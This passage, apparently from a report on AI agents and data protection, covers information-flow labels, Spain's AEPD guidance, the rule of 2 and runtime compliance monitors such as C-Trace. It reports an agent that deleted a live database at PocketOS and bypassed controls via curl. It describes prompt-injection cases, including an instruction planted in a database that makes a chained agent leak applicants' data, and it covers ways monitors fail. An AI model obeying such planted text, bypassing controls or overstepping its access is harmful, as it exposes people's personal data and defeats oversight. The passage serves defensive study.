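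Flowsh, built by Kim and colleagues, applies labels to the command line, where an agent can run almost any program. It monitors which files and websites a command opens, holds back changes to files until it has checked them, and blocks forbidden network requests before they leave. The researchers compared it with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee safety. On 17 office-type tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On a programming benchmark, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. Flowsh also stores each label with the file, so the label persists between sessions. An agent with memory needs something similar, or a note it took from an untrusted CV in March will look trustworthy in April. FIDES, Prudentia and Flowsh have several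 authors in common, most of them at Microsoft, so their results are not independent evidence.

Someone also has to assign the labels and write the rules. In Agent Framework, a tool that the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public. If that tool is the staff database, its absence records can be sent anywhere. Microsoft has asked developers whether the default should be stricter, and for personal data it surely should. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users must specify and maintain security policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, finds this worrying because he has trouble thinking such policies through himself.

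Even correct labels miss some combinations of data that are more sensitive than their parts. Where labels are levels such as "internal" and "personal", a result's label is never stricter than the strictest label among its inputs. The gap in a CV, the calendar entries and the change of working hours that together reveal an illness might each be labelled "internal", so a summary of all three would be "internal" too. Reader lists would not help if the same people may read all three. This is the question about aggregated data that NIST left open. An employer could foresee a few such combinations and write rules on sequences of steps for them, but not all of them.

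### When data reach another company's tool

Labels work only as long as every system that handles the data keeps them. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed how easily labels get lost in a test with three agents that each ran CaMeL. A coordinating agent was asked to send a summary of all job applicants to Julie on Slack, and it got the data from a database agent. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside address as well. Neither agent showed this text to its planning model. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its message to a notification agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user and sent the applicants' details to both Julie and the outside address.

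They also prove that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy of two or more agents has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data. Their repair sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached to the data. In the extended AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with the repair. The repair lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by only another 3.2 points. But every agent in the chain has to use it, which is much easier to arrange within one company than between several.

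For outside tools, Microsoft proposes sending the labels with each request and result in the Model Context Protocol, which Railway's server also uses. GitHub's server can already supply labels. For servers that do not, Microsoft has published a gateway that adds them, and it suggests cautious defaults, such as treating everything from a tool that requires a login as private. This is safer than Agent Framework's default, but it only protects data on the way into the agent and up to the next call. If the recruitment agent sends a CV to an outside testing service, the label can travel with the file, but the service has to read and act on it. The employer's trace ends with that call, and only the testing service has a record of who opened the CV afterwards.

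## Spain's data protection guidance: what an agent collects, remembers and shares

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) ties personal data to the purpose for which an organisation collected them. An employer that keeps absence records to pay sick leave, for example, may not simply reuse them to rank applicants, even if the ranking never leaves the company. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a 71-page guide from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), is the fullest official account of how these rules apply to agents. Pliauškaitė writes in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* that the AEPD was the first European authority to publish such detailed guidance on agents, a month after the UK regulator published a shorter commentary. The guide, which the AEPD presents as an introductory study, adds no duties to those in the GDPR.

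### Old processing by new means

The AEPD warns that the mere mention of agents can create a "technological fog", and it uses an everyday example to counter this. An agent notices a trip in an employee's calendar, contacts hotels, and checks exchange rates, transport, weather and news. It then buys the tickets and sends the employee an itinerary. An office assistant or an outside travel agency with access to the calendar could do the same job. In all three cases, the legal analysis starts with the same questions, such as what the purpose is, which data it requires and who receives the data.

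This is a good way to begin, because it removes the excuse that the technology is new. If a human HR assistant looked up sick leave to rank applicants, the employer would need a legal basis and, because health data belong to the GDPR's special categories, one of the narrow exceptions that permit their use. The same requirements apply when the recruitment agent does it.

An agent may send every document it reads to a company abroad and keep a verbatim record of its reasoning, which an office assistant would not normally do. The AEPD lists what an agent may add to an existing operation: more companies, more kinds of data, data about more people (including the employees who use it), longer storage in more places, new purposes and automated actions. If an agent uses the same data and services as the assistant it replaces, the organisation needs no new legal basis, though it still has to review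 its compliance. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026) concludes that an agent will often change the substance of the processing.

After such a change, the organisation has to update its record of processing activities (the list of data uses that the GDPR requires) and tell people about new recipients of their data and new storage periods. Whether it needs a full impact assessment depends on how the agent is used. For example, an agent may need one if it screens applicants but not if it books meeting rooms.

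### Controllers and processors

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. An employer that uses an agent remains a controller. These examples, adapted from the guide, show how the role of each outside service depends on what the agent exchanges with it.

| What the agent does | Role of the outside company |
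|---|---|
| Looks up an exchange rate without revealing the user | None under the GDPR |
| Has an impersonal text translated by a service that keeps a history for each user | Processor |
| Sends a traveller's details to a language model | Processor |
| Fetches an employee's bills from a car rental company | Separate controller |
| Sends a clinic's treatment costs to an insurer | Separate controller |
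| Runs entirely on another company's servers | Processor |

At one point the AEPD writes as if every service that receives personal data during the work were a processor. Read literally, that would include an airline, even though it keeps passenger records for its own legal and commercial reasons. The insurer example suggests it is better to ask whose purposes the recipient serves.

Roles can also shift after the contract is signed. A model supplier that trains on its customers' prompts is using them for its own purpose. This may be lawful, but the employer has to check. An agent might also accept a website's terms or consent to tracking on a traveller's behalf without asking them. To prevent this, the AEPD suggests that agents use one-time tokens with outside services instead of the user's identity.

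### A data-flow record for a travel agent

The AEPD expects controllers to document their data flows and to identify every third party and its role. It treats each call to an internet service as a partial output of the agent, even though the user may never see it. The guide contains no template, so the record below is an example with invented retention periods. In it, Elena works for a company in Madrid and is flying to London in May, three weeks after a knee operation. The agent runs on an Irish company's servers and uses a model hosted in the United States.

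| Data item | Source | Purpose | Recipient | Country | Retention | Copies in memory and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and destination | Calendar | Plan the trip | Agent provider (processor) | Ireland | 30 days after the trip | Trip summary in memory; prompt in log |
| Name, birth date, passport number | Staff travel profile | Issue the ticket | Airline (controller) | United Kingdom | Employer: until she leaves; airline: its own period | None in memory; booking call in log |
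| Need for a wheelchair | Elena's message | Arrange help at the airport | Airline (controller) | United Kingdom | Employer: end of the trip; airline: its own period | Note in memory; message and call in log |
| Prompt with the items above | Agent | Choose flights and hotel | Model supplier (processor) | United States | None, by contract | None at the supplier; copy in agent provider's log |
| Name and arrival time | Agent | Reserve a room | Hotel (controller) | United Kingdom | Hotel's own period | Hotel's name in memory; call in log |
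| Invoices | Airline, hotel | Keep accounts | Accounts department | Spain | Period set by accounting law | None in memory; amounts in log |

The fourth row should concern the company's data protection officer, because the model receives Elena's passport number when it needs only her wheelchair requirement to compare flights. The AEPD applies minimisation to each operation separately. In its example, an agent doesn't need the recipient's name to check an email's grammar, while the step that sends the email needs the name but doesn't need to analyse the text. The travel agent's harness could likewise insert the passport number into the final booking call without showing it to the model. In another AEPD example, an agent checking whether one employee is on a guest list can ask the organiser instead of downloading everyone's names.

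The rows for the United Kingdom and the United States list transfers outside the EU, for which the GDPR requires specific safeguards. Where these are missing, the AEPD advises the organisation to redesign the agent or choose another. A record written in advance covers only the flows that somebody expected. If the agent decides to reserve a table and sends Elena's name to a restaurant website, that flow will appear only in the trace, so the AEPD recommends tests that compare actual flows with declared ones.

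### What the agent remembers

A language model has no memory between sessions, so the agent's maker has to add one. The AEPD divides long-term memory into three kinds. Semantic memory holds facts, such as Elena's preference for aisle seats. Episodic memory holds past tasks that the agent can use as examples, such as how it booked the London trip. Procedural memory holds rules, some of which the agent may have rewritten itself. One might be "choose direct flights for travellers with reduced mobility", which came from Elena's data but no longer looks like her data.

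An organisation can put everything in one store and let the agent choose what to use, or give each purpose, case and user a separate store. The AEPD allows compromises but wants at least different processing operations kept apart. Otherwise, an agent that books travel and also helps with promotions could find the wheelchair note while comparing candidates for a job. A single store is also easier to exploit through what the AEPD calls model leakage, in which someone asks a series of harmless-looking questions and pieces the answers together. But an agent that kept only a separate memory for each trip would have to ask Elena about her seat every time.

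Even remembering a user's own preferences can cause problems. If the recruitment agent notes that one recruiter prefers five years' experience and ranks applicants accordingly, an applicant's chances depend on which recruiter opens her file. The AEPD recommends keeping user memory separate from the organisation's memory, so that user memory cannot influence certain decisions. The recruiter's note could then affect how the agent presents a shortlist but not who is on it.

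The AEPD recommends retention deadlines for each category of data, automatic expiry of old entries, removal of stored credentials and a way to switch off persistent memory for sensitive subtasks. Instructing the agent to ignore stored data does not replace these measures, because the data are still there. The guide does not suggest specific retention periods.

Updating a profile may not correct the agent's memory. By September Elena walks normally and has updated her travel profile, but the old memory note still exists and the agent orders another wheelchair. The AEPD warns of feedback loops in which an agent stores its own output and later relies on it. Here the September booking creates a new entry saying that Elena requested assistance, which makes the old note look current. If entries expire a year after their last use, the old note may never expire. The deadline should run from the date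 Elena supplied the information.

### One erasure request

In October Elena leaves the company and asks it to erase her travel data. Article 17 of the GDPR gives her this right on several grounds, one of which is that the company no longer needs the data. Under an exception, the company may keep invoices that accounting law requires. According to Secure Privacy's *GDPR Article 17 Right to Erasure*, Article 12(3) sets a deadline of one month, which can be extended by up to two more months for complex requests.

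An administrator can easily remove Elena's travel profile from the live database by looking up her employee number, deleting the profile and leaving the invoices. Backups of the kind that rescued PocketOS are another place to search, because they still contain the profile and restoring one would bring it back. The company can keep a minimal list of erased employee numbers and use it to delete those profiles again after every restoration.

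Many agents store memories in a vector database, which retrieves entries by similarity of meaning and may not find every entry about a person. A search for "Elena" finds the note about aisle seats but may miss "the traveller on the May London trip needs a wheelchair". Asking the agent what it remembers about Elena can miss entries for the same reason. The reliable method is for the agent to tag each entry with the people it concerns when writing it, which fits the AEPD's advice to catalogue memory with metadata.

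Personal data is harder to delete from summaries. Suppose the agent has noted that two of the five people in the Madrid sales team need step-free hotels. Deleting the wheelchair note does not change this summary. Removing names would not help either, because it contains none and colleagues can guess who the two are. The company could delete the summary and generate a new one from the remaining data if it knows which sources the old one used. Information-flow labels would help if they also identified each source. The general rule about direct flights can probably stay, because it no longer identifies anyone.

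The logs come next, and they contain her message, the prompts and the booking calls. The company may have grounds to keep some of this, for instance to defend itself against a legal claim, but it would struggle to justify keeping all of it. If the logs are hash-chained, deleting an entry outright also makes them look tampered with.

The agent provider and the model supplier are processors and must follow the company's instructions to delete Elena's data. The airline and the hotel are controllers with their own retention duties. Under Article 19, the company must tell them about the erasure unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but it cannot delete their records. Nobody will tell the restaurant, because it is not in the data-flow record. If any supplier has trained a model on Elena's messages, deleting them from its database will not change the model's weights.

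Organisations had trouble erasing personal data well before agents had memories. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, published the results of a joint investigation of 764 controllers in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). CADE's *EDPB report highlights gaps in implementation of the right to erasure* lists weak internal procedures, uncertainty about retention periods and difficulties with backups among the findings. Some controllers anonymised data instead of deleting them, and according to Matheson's *EDPB publishes CEF report on the right to erasure*, the authorities judged some of these techniques inadequate. The investigation did not concern agents, but a company that cannot reliably erase data from its backups is unlikely to do better with summaries that an agent wrote.

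### The privacy cost of a good log

The PocketOS deletion was a strong reason to keep detailed logs. The AEPD agrees that logs protect people by allowing audits and deterring abuse, but it also treats them as a second memory with its own risks. A complete record of an agent's work also records the employees who use it, which the AEPD warns can become "hyper-surveillance".

For traceability, the AEPD wants a record of the information used in the agent's reasoning, the sources it consulted, and the inputs and outputs of each service. Repeating a decision also requires the intermediate data and the settings that control randomness. Yet the AEPD also tells organisations to log only what is essential, replace users' names with pseudonyms and set expiry dates. It leaves each controller to balance traceability against these limits, which is reasonable given how much uses differ but gives a small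 company little guidance.

The guide's most useful compromise is on how to log the use of shared components. If one model serves travel, recruitment and payroll, its log will combine Elena's operation, her application for promotion and her salary. The AEPD therefore recommends that the model's operator record only the origin and type of each request, while the controller, here Elena's employer, keeps the content in a separate log for each purpose. If the employer has saved the prompt, an investigator could then get it from the employer even if the model developer kept nothing.

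A company can also keep events longer than content. Most of the fields needed to investigate the PocketOS deletion, such as the time, tool, credential ID and approval, reveal little about the people whose data the agent handled. The sensitive parts are mainly the prompts and the arguments of tool calls. If an agent runs 40 times a day, the company accumulates the full content of 14,600 runs in a year. Deleting content after 30 days leaves 1,200 at any time, or 92% fewer for a thief to steal or a curious manager to read. But the company then cannot fully reconstruct a run when a complaint arrives in the third month. That may be acceptable for hotel bookings, but much less so for job applications, because a rejected applicant may take months to find out that an agent ranked her.

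Hash chains and erasure are compatible if the designer plans for both. In the toy chain for the PocketOS log, someone could erase an entry's text, keep its code number and still verify the chain. In a real log, the number would be a hash of the text, so anyone who suspects that an entry read "Elena needs a wheelchair" could hash those words and compare the result, even after the text is erased. To prevent this, the logger should add a long random value to each text before hashing it, and delete that value along with the text.

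### The rule of 2

The AEPD also describes a minimum safeguard for agents. Without human supervision, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

1. It processes input that an outsider may have written.
2. It can access sensitive data or systems.
3. It can take consequential actions, such as sending a message or changing a record.

The idea comes from a security policy for Chromium, the software Google's Chrome browser is based on. The policy told developers not to write code that handles untrusted input, uses a programming language prone to memory errors and runs with high privileges all at once. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapted the idea to agents and also drew on Willison's "lethal trifecta". Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it covers any change the agent makes, so it applies to an injected command to delete files as well as to a leak.

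The recruitment agent has all three properties, since it reads CVs, can open staff records and sends email. Its employer could block access to the staff records, accept only input from verified sources, or have a person approve each message. Accepting only verified input would not work in recruitment, where strangers write most of the input. Meta's example is a travel assistant that searches the web and holds private data. A person confirms every booking and payment, and the assistant may open only web addresses supplied by trusted sources, never one it has composed, because an address can carry stolen data. The AEPD's travel agent reads the news, has access to a calendar and buys tickets, and the guide mentions no approval. The AEPD uses that example to explain legal roles, but as described the agent seems to break the rule.

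Meta counts the three properties within a session and assumes that a new session begins with an empty context, but an agent with long-term memory may carry information over. It could read a malicious CV on Monday, save a note about it, and open the staff records on Tuesday in a session that contains no CV. The AEPD partly addresses this problem by counting changes to long-term memory as actions. To address it fully, the organisation would also have to treat Monday's note as untrusted input on Tuesday.

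The rule targets attacks and does little about mistakes. As far as the published accounts show, no outsider's text influenced the agent at PocketOS. The agent had two of the rule's properties, access to a live database and the ability to act on it, so the deletion complied with the rule. Meta says the rule does not cover agents' errors or excessive privileges. The AEPD calls it a starting point for security and adds that data protection also requires accurate, unbiased and minimal data.

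The quality of supervision also depends heavily on the supervisor. Meta concedes that a user may confirm a warning blindly, and that approval fits poorly with agents that work in the background. The AEPD is more demanding than most about what counts as supervision. It expects the supervisor to have the authority to change the outcome, suitable training, freedom from pressure, the relevant information and enough time for each decision. A recruiter who has to approve 60 rejection letters in a morning does not have enough time for each one, and probably lacks the relevant information too.

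### The Dutch warning

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), was blunter than the AEPD. On February 12, 2026, six days before the Spanish guide appeared, it warned against using OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that acts on its user's computer, and similar agents. PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open-source AI agents as a Trojan horse for hackers* (2026) reports that the AP cited major risks of data breaches, account takeovers and unauthorised remote access. Users give OpenClaw full access to their computer, including email, files and online services. Such an installation has all three properties in the rule of 2, so the AEPD would presumably also object to running it unsupervised.

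The AEPD's tone is still quite different from the AP's. It thinks that rejecting agents irrationally could be as harmful as accepting them uncritically, and that agents could even improve privacy, for example by automatically checking suppliers' changing terms. Much of this contrast arises because the AP was warning about products that people can install themselves with hardly any restrictions, while the AEPD leaves household use aside and writes for organisations that can limit what an agent does. The two come closest on employees who set up their own agents outside company policy, which the AEPD calls "Build Your Own Agentic". Connecting OpenClaw to a work mailbox in this way would go against the advice of both authorities.

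The Dutch government cited the AP's warning in an answer to parliament, published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. It said that users of autonomous assistants can hardly tell where their data end up, and that it may become unclear who is responsible for what an assistant does. The AEPD is firmer about responsibility, at least for organisations. It says the controller is responsible for the processing and cannot pass that responsibility to the employee who was supposed to supervise the agent.

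## Two research systems that check an agent's steps against rules

A controller that wants to prevent a violation, not just explain it afterwards, needs a runtime check, which is a test that a program applies to an agent's step before the agent carries it out. Information-flow labels support one such check, but they cover only who may see data and who may have tampered with it. Two research groups proposed broader checks in 2026. Kaptein and colleagues define rules that depend on everything the agent has done so far in a task. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, turn four GDPR duties into rules that apply to a conversation and test them on four agents.

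### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Kaptein and colleagues write each rule, which they call a policy, as a function:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

The result is the probability that a proposed step would violate the policy. The function has four inputs:

- A is the agent's identity, together with what the organisation has registered about it, such as its owner, purpose, risk class and tools.
- P is the path so far, an ordered list of completed steps with the type, input and output of each.
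- s* is the proposed step. It has a type and an input but no output, because it hasn't happened yet.
- Σ is the state of the organisation, meaning facts that no single agent's path contains, such as which other agents have opened which kinds of data.

Suppose a sales agent is allowed to read customer records and email outside suppliers. Its employer rates the sensitivity of data from 0 to 4, rates customer records 4, and adopts one of the paper's sample policies. Under this policy, the score for a message to an outsider is the highest sensitivity rating of any data the agent has encountered during the task, divided by 4. Every other step scores 0.

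| Proposed step | Highest sensitivity so far | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email a supplier | 0 | 0/4 = 0 | Allowed |
| Read customer records | 0 | 0, because nothing leaves the company | Allowed |
| Email the same supplier again | 4 | 4/4 = 1 | Refused |

The two emails could have the same text. If the agent had read only an internal price list rated 2, the second email would have scored 0.5, and the employer could have made the agent wait for a person's approval. The approval then becomes a step in the path, so other policies can be based on it.

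The organisational state matters when several agents work together. In the paper's example, a bank must keep its advisory side separate from its trading side. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so the breach would show up only in a record that covers both.

Kaptein and colleagues require every policy to be deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same score. An auditor who has the inputs can then recompute any decision. That would be much harder if a second language model judged each step.

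### Why prompts and permissions fall short

Fixed permissions cannot express the rule in the table. Two permissions, one for reading customer records and one for outside email, give four settings. If the employer grants both, the agent can send the forbidden email. Each of the other three forbids something the employer wants to allow. In the paper's terms, ordinary access control is a policy that uses only the agent's identity and the type of step, and always returns 0 or 1. An access system could withdraw the email permission once the agent had read the records, but it would then be tracking the path, as Kaptein and colleagues propose.

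A prompt can state the rule, for example as "never email outsiders after opening customer records", but it cannot enforce it. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports that giving an agent the text of a policy reduced violations but left substantial errors. According to *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), agents can break a rule without any attacker, even when every earlier step was correct. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules that exist only in a prompt "Pretty Please" policies and advises against relying on them where a hard control is available.

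A hard control works only if the agent cannot bypass it. An agent that can run code may call an outside service directly, as the PocketOS agent did with curl. Kaptein and colleagues list this as an open problem and recommend restricting or sandboxing code execution in high-risk uses. They also want the agent to stop whenever the checking program is unavailable, which is safe but makes that program a single point of failure.

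### Scores that are not yet probabilities

An organisation will have many policies, and Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores for a step as follows:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

If two policies return 0.5 and 0.2, the combined score is 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.6. The organisation also sets a risk budget, which is the expected number of violating tasks it will accept. If 1,000 tasks each end with a score of 0.002, the expected number is two.

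This arithmetic requires calibrated scores, meaning that about 70% of the steps that score 0.7 are violations. The score of 1 in the sales example is not calibrated, since it came from a sensitivity scale that the employer chose, and many emails sent after reading customer records would be harmless. Kaptein and colleagues call calibration the central open problem, because it requires many runs in which someone has marked the true violations, and no large enough collection exists. The formula also assumes that the policies are independent. Ten policies that each return 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, even if all ten react to the same feature of the same email. This is one reason the researchers suggest running a new policy for a while without enforcing it.

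Two of the researchers work at Kyvvu, the company that supplies the paper's reference implementation. The program described in Kyvvu's documentation is simpler than the theory. Each rule returns true or false, and the customer assigns it a severity. By default, the most severe failure determines whether the program allows the step, warns or blocks. Severity scores are easier to explain to an auditor than uncalibrated probabilities, but they cannot support a risk budget. The program discards a task's history when the task ends, so, like Meta's Rule of Two, it can miss an injected instruction that reaches a later task through the agent's memory.

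One sample rule in the documentation shows how easily a rule can be written backwards. It is meant to require human approval before an agent that has read customer and product data sends a message. But the rule lets a step pass when all of its conditions hold, and one condition is that nobody has given approval. A deterministic program applying the rule as printed would therefore always let the unapproved message through and reject the approved one, along with almost every other step. The same page warns against this mistake a few lines earlier.

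The researchers have a financial interest in the idea. IO+'s *Keeping AI agents in check* (2026) reports that Kyvvu raised €1 million in August and that financial, insurance and healthcare organisations in the Netherlands already run its product. The company says that each check takes less than a millisecond. IO+ gives no figures on how many violations the product has caught or how many legitimate steps it has blocked. The argument about the four permission settings is sound regardless of the researchers' interest, but the only evidence for the product's performance is the company's own claims. Besanson, who works at a university, agrees in *SARC* (2026) that prompts and fixed permissions are insufficient, and he regards path policies as complementary to his own framework.

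### From a conversation to a series of events

Kahani and her co-authors all work at Carleton University in Canada, and their paper lists no company affiliation. Their monitor, C-Trace, sits between the agent and its tools. It turns each step into one of six types of event: a user message, an agent message, a tool call, a tool result, a consent or an erasure request. It then labels each event with the categories of personal data it contains and the purposes it serves. An extractor program finds the data categories in the text. The purposes come mainly from a table in which the organisation assigns each tool a purpose.

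The paper's main example is a shopping assistant. The shop has declared three purposes: support, sales and marketing. It lists the email address and order number as necessary for support, and only the email address for marketing. A conversation adapted from the paper would produce these events:

| What happens | Type of event | Data categories | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer gives her email address | User message | Email address | None |
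| Agent looks up her order | Tool call | Email address, order number | Support |
| Customer says she agreed to marketing yesterday | User message | None | None |
| Agent tries to send a marketing email | Tool call | Email address | Marketing |

C-Trace blocks the last step because the series contains no consent to marketing. The customer's statement does not count, since only the shop's own opt-in mechanism can create a consent event. If such statements counted, anyone could get around the rule by what they told the agent.

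Four rules apply to the series:

1. Before the agent processes personal data for a purpose, the person must have consented to that purpose, unless the shop has exempted it as a legitimate interest.
2. Every purpose must be one that the shop has declared.
3. A tool call may carry only data that the shop has listed as necessary for at least one of the call's purposes.
4. After a person has asked for erasure, no later event may disclose that person's identifier.

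The third rule covers data minimisation. If C(e) is the set of data categories in a tool call e, and N(p) is the set that the shop considers necessary for purpose p, then C(e) must be a subset of the union of N(p) over all of the call's purposes. A support lookup that includes a date of birth fails, because {email address, order number, date of birth} is not a subset of {email address, order number}. C-Trace can block such a call or remove the date of birth and check again.

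The rules simplify the law considerably. The consent rule requires only an earlier consent, so it would still be satisfied if a customer opted in to marketing on Monday and withdrew on Tuesday. *Monitoring the GDPR* (Arfelt, Basin and Debois, 2019) had already handled this case with a rule that consent must not have been withdrawn since it was given. It also checked that data was deleted within 30 days of a request, whereas the erasure rule in C-Trace only stops the agent from repeating the person's identifier. A memory note about "the traveller on the May London trip" contains no identifier, so the rule would probably not block it.

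### The tests and their results

Kahani and colleagues tested a shopping assistant, an airline agent, a medical records agent and a bank agent that checks new customers' identities. Each faced 400 hostile dialogues, with 100 aimed at each rule. A program wrote half of these by rewording a few requests in different styles, such as false urgency or legal jargon. The other half opened with a real attack prompt from published collections and then named the tool to use. Each agent also received 100 harmless dialogues, half of which looked suspicious because, for example, the customer volunteered an address. All four agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and were set up not to refuse requests, so that the results would measure the monitor rather than the model's caution.

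The table averages the results over the four agents. Presidio is Microsoft's software for detecting personal data.

| | No monitor | Keyword filter | Presidio | C-Trace, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing without consent | 80% | 78% | 78% | 0% |
| Use for an undeclared purpose | 60% | 49% | 55% | 0% |
| Collection of unnecessary data | 77% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Disclosure after an erasure request | 43% | 41% | 41% | 0% |
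| Harmless dialogues wrongly blocked | 0% | 32% | 2% | 0% |

Without a monitor, the agents committed violations in 1,033 of the 1,600 hostile dialogues, and C-Trace stopped all of these violations. The two filters did badly on consent and erasure because they check one message at a time and don't track what the customer agreed to earlier. The keyword filter also blocked nearly every harmless request to the bank agent, which needs identity documents for its work. Checking the rules added a median of 1.8 microseconds per event, and 95% of checks took at most 3.6 microseconds. A production-quality extractor would probably take much longer than checking the rules.

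C-Trace's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the separate program that decided whether each attack had succeeded used the same policy and the same kind of event record. If the labels are correct, a monitor without bugs has to score 100%, and the researchers acknowledge that this result follows from the test's design. As a cross-check, they gave GPT-4o mini the text of the GDPR and had it judge 251 of the violations. It agreed in 88% of cases overall but in only 71% of those about consent.

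The more informative test introduced labelling errors. When the extractor missed 10% of data categories, up to 12% of violations got through, depending on the agent and the rule. When it missed half, up to 60% did. In a separate test, the extractor added wrong categories at a rate of 10%, and C-Trace blocked up to 16% of harmless dialogues. At the 16% rate, if one dialogue in 10,000 contained a violation, C-Trace would block roughly 1,600 harmless dialogues for every real violation. The test errors were random, while a real extractor tends to fail systematically, for instance in a language it handles poorly.

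### What each result depends on

Neither paper proves that an agent obeys the law. Kaptein and colleagues show by logical argument that fixed permissions cannot express certain rules, but report no measurements. Kahani and colleagues wrote their rules in three programming or specification languages and compared the verdicts between versions, using 400 conversations for one pair and 720 for another. They found no differences. This is good evidence that C-Trace applies the rules as intended, but it does not prove it, and it cannot show that the rules are right. Kahani and colleagues also measured violation rates, but only for one small model in artificial conversations.

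Both systems depend on people to label data and tools correctly. If the employer in the sales example had rated customer records 0, the second email would have gone out. The recruitment agent's run on Tuesday shows a less obvious weakness in C-Trace, whose minimisation rule covers only the data sent in a tool call, not the data returned. To open an internal applicant's staff file, the agent might send only her employee number and get back her absence record. The model then ranks her lower without calling any tool. C-Trace could apply the rule only when the agent emailed the outside consultant, and only if the extractor recognised a mention of sick leave as health data.

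The employer could avoid much of this by splitting the staff database into two tools and assigning absence records to payroll, a purpose it has not declared for the recruitment agent. C-Trace would then block the request before any data came back. Labelling a few tools by hand is probably also more reliable than having a program find health data in free text.

Besanson found a similar pattern in a simulated purchasing task. His system allowed no forbidden actions when the rules captured them exactly. In other tests, the remaining violations increased with errors in the rules and their enforcement. Improving the checking program would therefore achieve little in either system.

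### Legal standards that resist formal rules

The GDPR permits an organisation to collect only the data necessary for its purpose, but necessity is hard to define for a machine. Arfelt and colleagues concluded that a monitor could not check data minimisation. They tried the rule that an organisation must eventually use whatever it collects, but a finite log cannot prove that data will never be used. The rule is also too strict, because an airline may reasonably ask for an emergency contact that it will almost certainly never use. C-Trace avoids the problem by having a person list the necessary data. Somebody at the shop decides that a refund requires an email address and an order number, and the monitor only compares each call with that list.

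Even a regulator can get such a decision wrong. The French railway company SNCF Connect required customers to give their title, "Monsieur" or "Madame", when they bought tickets online. An association complained, but in 2021 the French data protection authority found no infringement. The Court of Justice's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025) announced, however, that a title is not objectively indispensable for a rail ticket when its purpose is to personalise commercial messages. If the company had run C-Trace with "title" on its list, the monitor would have approved every sale.

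COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, considers "legal by design" a contradiction in terms. It holds that legal norms cannot apply themselves and that people can contest them because they require interpretation. A customer can argue with an official about whether her title is necessary, but she has no such opportunity when a system applies a set of permitted data categories she has never seen.

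Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, had language models translate GDPR articles into formal rules and then asked people to review a selection. The translations worked best for duties with explicit triggers, such as those under the right to take one's data to a competitor. They were unreliable for absolute rights, narrow exceptions and failures to act. In one case, a manufacturer's HR department wanted anxiety scores and medication data from an outside occupational health service. The GDPR permits the health service to process such data for occupational medicine. The generated rule was logically consistent and passed the automated reviewers, but it extended that exception to the whole programme and wrongly allowed HR to use the data for staffing decisions.

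In *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024) divide the work between software and legal experts. Software can check whether a rule is enforceable, meaning that some monitor could always prevent a violation by stopping or triggering actions. Legal experts are meant to judge whether the rule is an acceptable reading of the law, although the researchers' preliminary case study involved none. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) also has people settle vague terms for each case before the machine applies them, and suggests that a system could store several interpretations. If these were dated, a company could at least show which interpretation it followed before a court changed it.

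The objection from legal theory holds for certification, since no monitor can declare an agent lawful, but it is weaker against modest uses. A rule that blocks marketing emails without a recorded opt-in needs little interpretation, and simple rules do find real failures. Arfelt and colleagues ran their rules on an old log of 12,151 events from 587 grant applications to a Danish foundation and found 17 violations. Eight were applications that the applicants had withdrawn but the foundation had never deleted. The log could show only that the foundation had claimed a legal basis for using the data, not that the claim would hold up in court.

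### Harm without a broken rule

*PolicyBank* (2026) points out that such systems assume their rules are complete and correct, so they enforce them as written, including any gaps. In Besanson's words, an agent whose rules miss a type of harm is "auditable against the wrong specification". In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) note that customer-service agents also break policy by leaving out a required step, such as confirming the customer's identity, and that checks on single actions do not guide an agent through a whole procedure. Their system tracks the procedure and tells the agent which steps are still missing. Kyvvu's rules can also cover some omissions by requiring one step before another.

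Some violations are harder to detect because no single run reveals them. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) considers rules that forbid an agent's disclosures from depending on information outside its stated purpose. It proves that a monitor that reads one run at a time, and never flags a compliant run, will miss every violation of this type, because the evidence lies in the difference between two runs. Nine language models approved nearly every step of a constructed example when shown the steps separately, but recognised the violation when shown both runs together.

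Tuesday's ranking is a violation of this sort. A list that puts an applicant fourth looks ordinary. To find out whether her sick leave affected her position, the employer would have to repeat the request without the absence record and compare the rankings, preferably several times, because the model's output is partly random. C-Trace does not make such comparisons, and the policies of Kaptein and colleagues evaluate one proposed step at a time.

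An agent's behaviour can also change slowly while every run passes its checks. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) calls this hidden drift. Kaptein and colleagues, who list drift among their open problems, suggest tracking how an agent's scores change over time, but this will not help if the scores stay at zero. For example, a recruitment agent might invite fewer part-time workers each month without opening a forbidden record or sending a forbidden email. The employer would notice only by comparing the invitations over several months.

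## The EU AI Act: logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports

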